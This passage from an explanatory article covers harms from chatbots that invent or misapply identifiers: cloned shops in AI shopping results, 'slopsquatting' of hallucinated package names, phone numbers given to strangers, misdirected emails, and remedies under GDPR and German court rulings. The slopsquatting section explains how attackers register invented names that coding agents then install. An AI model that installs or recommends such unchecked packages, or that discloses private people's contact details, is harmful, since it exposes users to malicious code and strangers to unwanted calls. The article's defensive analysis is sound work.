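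Smaller brands fared worse, as smaller banks did in Netcraft's test of login pages. Questions about regional websites also seemed to produce more risky sites than other questions did, probably because many brands have no separate site for each country, so the only page that fits the question may be an impostor's. A shopping assistant should be able to say when a brand has no regional site.

Criminals can also exploit a shop's closure. Android Authority describes copies of Russell & Bromley's website that appeared after the British shoe seller stopped trading independently, and reports that such cloned shops turned up in ChatGPT's shopping results. People still search for the old name, but the copies may no longer have an active official site to compete with.

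### Registering a name that a model invents

To exploit an invented identifier, a criminal must predict it and then get control of it. Phone numbers are poor targets because a model's invented digits are hard to predict and phone companies usually don't let customers choose an arbitrary number.

Package names and domains are different because anyone can register an unused one cheaply, and models often repeat the same inventions, as Spracklen and colleagues found for packages. If a model included a particular invented package name in one of every 10,000 programming answers, a million answers would contain it 100 times. The command to install that package fails until somebody registers the name, and then it runs whatever code the owner has uploaded.

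Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting". The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, though no package had that name. As a harmless demonstration, he uploaded an empty package under it. He reported in 2024 that it had received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Company systems often install the same package many times, so this is not a count of people, but it shows that an invented name can attract real use.

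Registration also weakens the existence check. A program that looks up each package in PyPI or npm will reject an invented name only until a criminal registers it. Once an invented identifier belongs to someone, the error is harder to detect and more harmful. Before installing a package, a developer should check how old it is, who maintains it and whether its documentation matches the task.

The public registers have some defences. npm refuses new names that differ from an existing name only in punctuation, and PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project so that nobody can install it while administrators investigate. Both registers remove malicious packages after reports. But a malicious package with a plausible name that resembles no existing one looks like any other new project. A register could reserve the names that models invent most often, though it would have to keep testing new models,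 and some honest developers would lose names they wanted.

Companies that write software have more control, since they can limit installation to an approved list or an internal copy of the register. They can also record the exact packages a project uses so that a later run can't add one unnoticed. Waiting a week or two before installing newly published packages gives others time to find malicious ones. These limits matter most for coding agents that install packages without asking, because no person sees the unfamiliar name.

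A bank can register some of the web domains that a model is likely to invent, but it can't predict all of them. If a criminal registers one that contains the bank's trademark, the bank can ask the hosting company to shut the site down or use the international dispute procedure for domain names. That procedure usually takes about two months, while a fraudulent login page can do its damage in a few days. An assistant can avoid most of the risk by taking banks' login addresses from a list that a person has checked.

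### People who receive the calls

Eileen Guo's May 2026 article in MIT Technology Review described several people whose phone numbers chatbots had given out, including the Israeli developer who received customer service calls. The article's complaint figures come from a company that sells the removal of personal data. The company benefits if the problem looks large, and it hears mostly from people who already worry about their privacy. Its counts can't show how many people receive misdirected calls, and a rise in complaints could reflect publicity as much as more errors.

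A chatbot can also give the right number to someone who should not have it. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) reports that Yael Eiger and two collaborators are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. A correct number can do more harm than a wrong one if, for instance, the person asking is a stalker.

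Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes asking five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, apparently taken from a 2016 document request to a US government agency. It also gave his former address, from the same file. When he asked for another number, it gave the number of a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give his phone number, even though he made up an emergency for Grok and told Claude he had forgotten a number he once had.

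The refusals did not cover everything. Perplexity gave Novak's username on the messaging service Signal. When given a number that he shares publicly, Gemini correctly named him as its owner. This is one person's informal test, but it shows that a rule against giving out a person's number may not cover other contact details or looking up who owns a number.

A rule of this kind would also not have protected the Spanish engineer whom Pérez Colomé calls Fernando. People asked Gemini for the number of a pharmacy or a car wash, not for his, and a filter for private people would not block a reply about a business. To protect him, the system would have to check whether the number belongs to the business.

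### A correct address for the wrong purpose

Journalists at the technology news site 404 Media have received misdirected messages even though the chatbot gave their correct email address. A man in Russia who had lost his Instagram account asked ChatGPT whether he could email Meta. ChatGPT replied that he probably couldn't, later recommended contacting journalists, gave him the address of Jason Koebler at 404 Media, and wrote the message for him. Koebler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* that dozens of clearly AI-written messages arrived over a few months. One sender asked for an independent investigation into why an iPhone had no Verizon service.

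When the journalists began asking these people how they had found the site, everyone who replied named a chatbot. They shared a handful of their ChatGPT conversations, which support the explanation but are too few to show how often ChatGPT recommends the site. Some of the tips were worth investigating, so not every referral was a mistake.

The address would pass every check on the identifier because it exists, is in use and belongs to Koebler. The error is the choice of contact. An alternative contact is useful only if it can solve the problem, and a journalist can't restore an Instagram account. If a company offers no human support, the useful answer is to say so and explain its appeal process.

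### Getting a number out of the answers

Someone in Fernando's position should first ask callers for a screenshot showing the question, the chatbot, the date and any sources. If the answer cites a page that lists the number, they should ask that site to correct it, then ask the search engine to refresh its copy. Archived and copied pages may continue to supply the number for some time.

If no page lists the number, the request has to go to the AI company. OpenAI has a form for asking it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, and Google has forms for removing contact details from search results. Google's forms may not help with a number that a model makes up, because there may be no search result to remove. The request should include the exact number and examples of the businesses that callers were trying to reach. The company can easily check that the person controls the phone line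 by sending it a code.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people in the European Union ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them or, in certain circumstances, erase it. The company normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. If it refuses, the person can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. A mobile number that identifies Fernando is personal data, and an answer that presents it as a pharmacy's is inaccurate, so he has a reasonable case even though the caller never asked about him.

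Regulators have accepted that correcting false personal data may be technically difficult. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority required OpenAI to let people, including non-users, have false personal data in ChatGPT's answers corrected, or erased if correction was impossible. When the service returned to Italy later that month, OpenAI offered erasure and told the authority that correction was not yet technically possible.

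In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. A phone number should be easier to block, because a program can match the exact digits wherever they appear.

What "erasure" means depends on how the model produced the number. If the model memorised it, the company could remove it from the data for the next model, but the current weights would still hold it. Methods exist for making a trained model forget particular facts, but they can leave traces or damage other knowledge. If the model composed the number, there is no stored copy to delete. More training could make the model less likely to produce those digits, but it might make another person's number more likely instead.

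Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that they don't, and that people's rights therefore apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, decided that it depends on the model and on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. Both positions allow Fernando to object to the output, so the disagreement matters less to him than it seems.

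| Remedy | Number copied from a web page | Number memorised in training | Number composed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or delete the page | works once copies are gone | helps only future models | no effect |
| Remove the number from training data | no effect while a search still finds the page | helps only future models | no effect |
| Block that number in answers | works | works | works, but the model may give another stranger's number |
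| Give a business's number only if its own site confirms it | works | works | works |

Blocking a number is the quickest remedy that doesn't depend on the cause, though the company has to keep a record of the number to block it. Filters on names have worse side effects. In late 2024, ChatGPT would stop responding whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. A current phone number normally belongs to one customer, so blocking it affects few others, but the block should end if the number passes to a business.

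The filter protects only people who have found out why strangers are calling them and have persuaded the company to act. Confirming each business's number before showing it would protect everyone else too, but it would require more searches and leave more answers without a number.

### When an AI answer is the company's own statement

Two German courts have treated AI search answers as Google's own statements, which makes it harder for the company to shift responsibility to the sites it draws on. In the more recent case, Google's AI Mode falsely reported that a senior doctor in Aachen had sexually harassed his secretary and received a suspended prison sentence. The events involved another former professor at the same institution. The doctor asked Google to remove the statements, but it declined in mid-September 2026.

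On September 24, the Aachen Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating three versions of the text, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026), the court reasoned that a search engine that writes a summary makes new statements of its own and doesn't merely display other people's. The articles that the AI answer cited did not mention the doctor. The court also found that Google could easily have discovered the error by reviewing the text after he complained. The court issued this urgent order without hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

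The Aachen court relied on a May 2026 decision by the Munich I Regional Court about two publishers that Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The Munich court rejected this because the summary reads as a complete answer and the publishers would otherwise have nobody to hold responsible. It also refused Google the protection that EU law gives to services that only pass on other people's content. Google announced an appeal but then settled, so no higher court has ruled on the reasoning. In the United States, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 in a defamation case over ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host had embezzled money.

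Neither German case involved a phone number. A wrong number is not an accusation, so Fernando would have to show that it violated his privacy or data protection rights, not that it harmed his reputation. But a ban on giving one phone number as a business's contact would be easier to enforce than a ban on a false story, because a court would not have to decide whether each new wording counts as the same statement, and anyone could check whether the company had obeyed.

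The reasoning could also help callers who reach a criminal. If an AI answer that gives a false airline number is Google's own statement, Google can't defend itself just by pointing to the hacked page the number came from. But a caller seeking compensation would still have to show that Google had a duty to check the number and that the answer caused the loss. The German orders did not decide either point. A screenshot of the answer would be important evidence, because the same question may produce a different number the next day.
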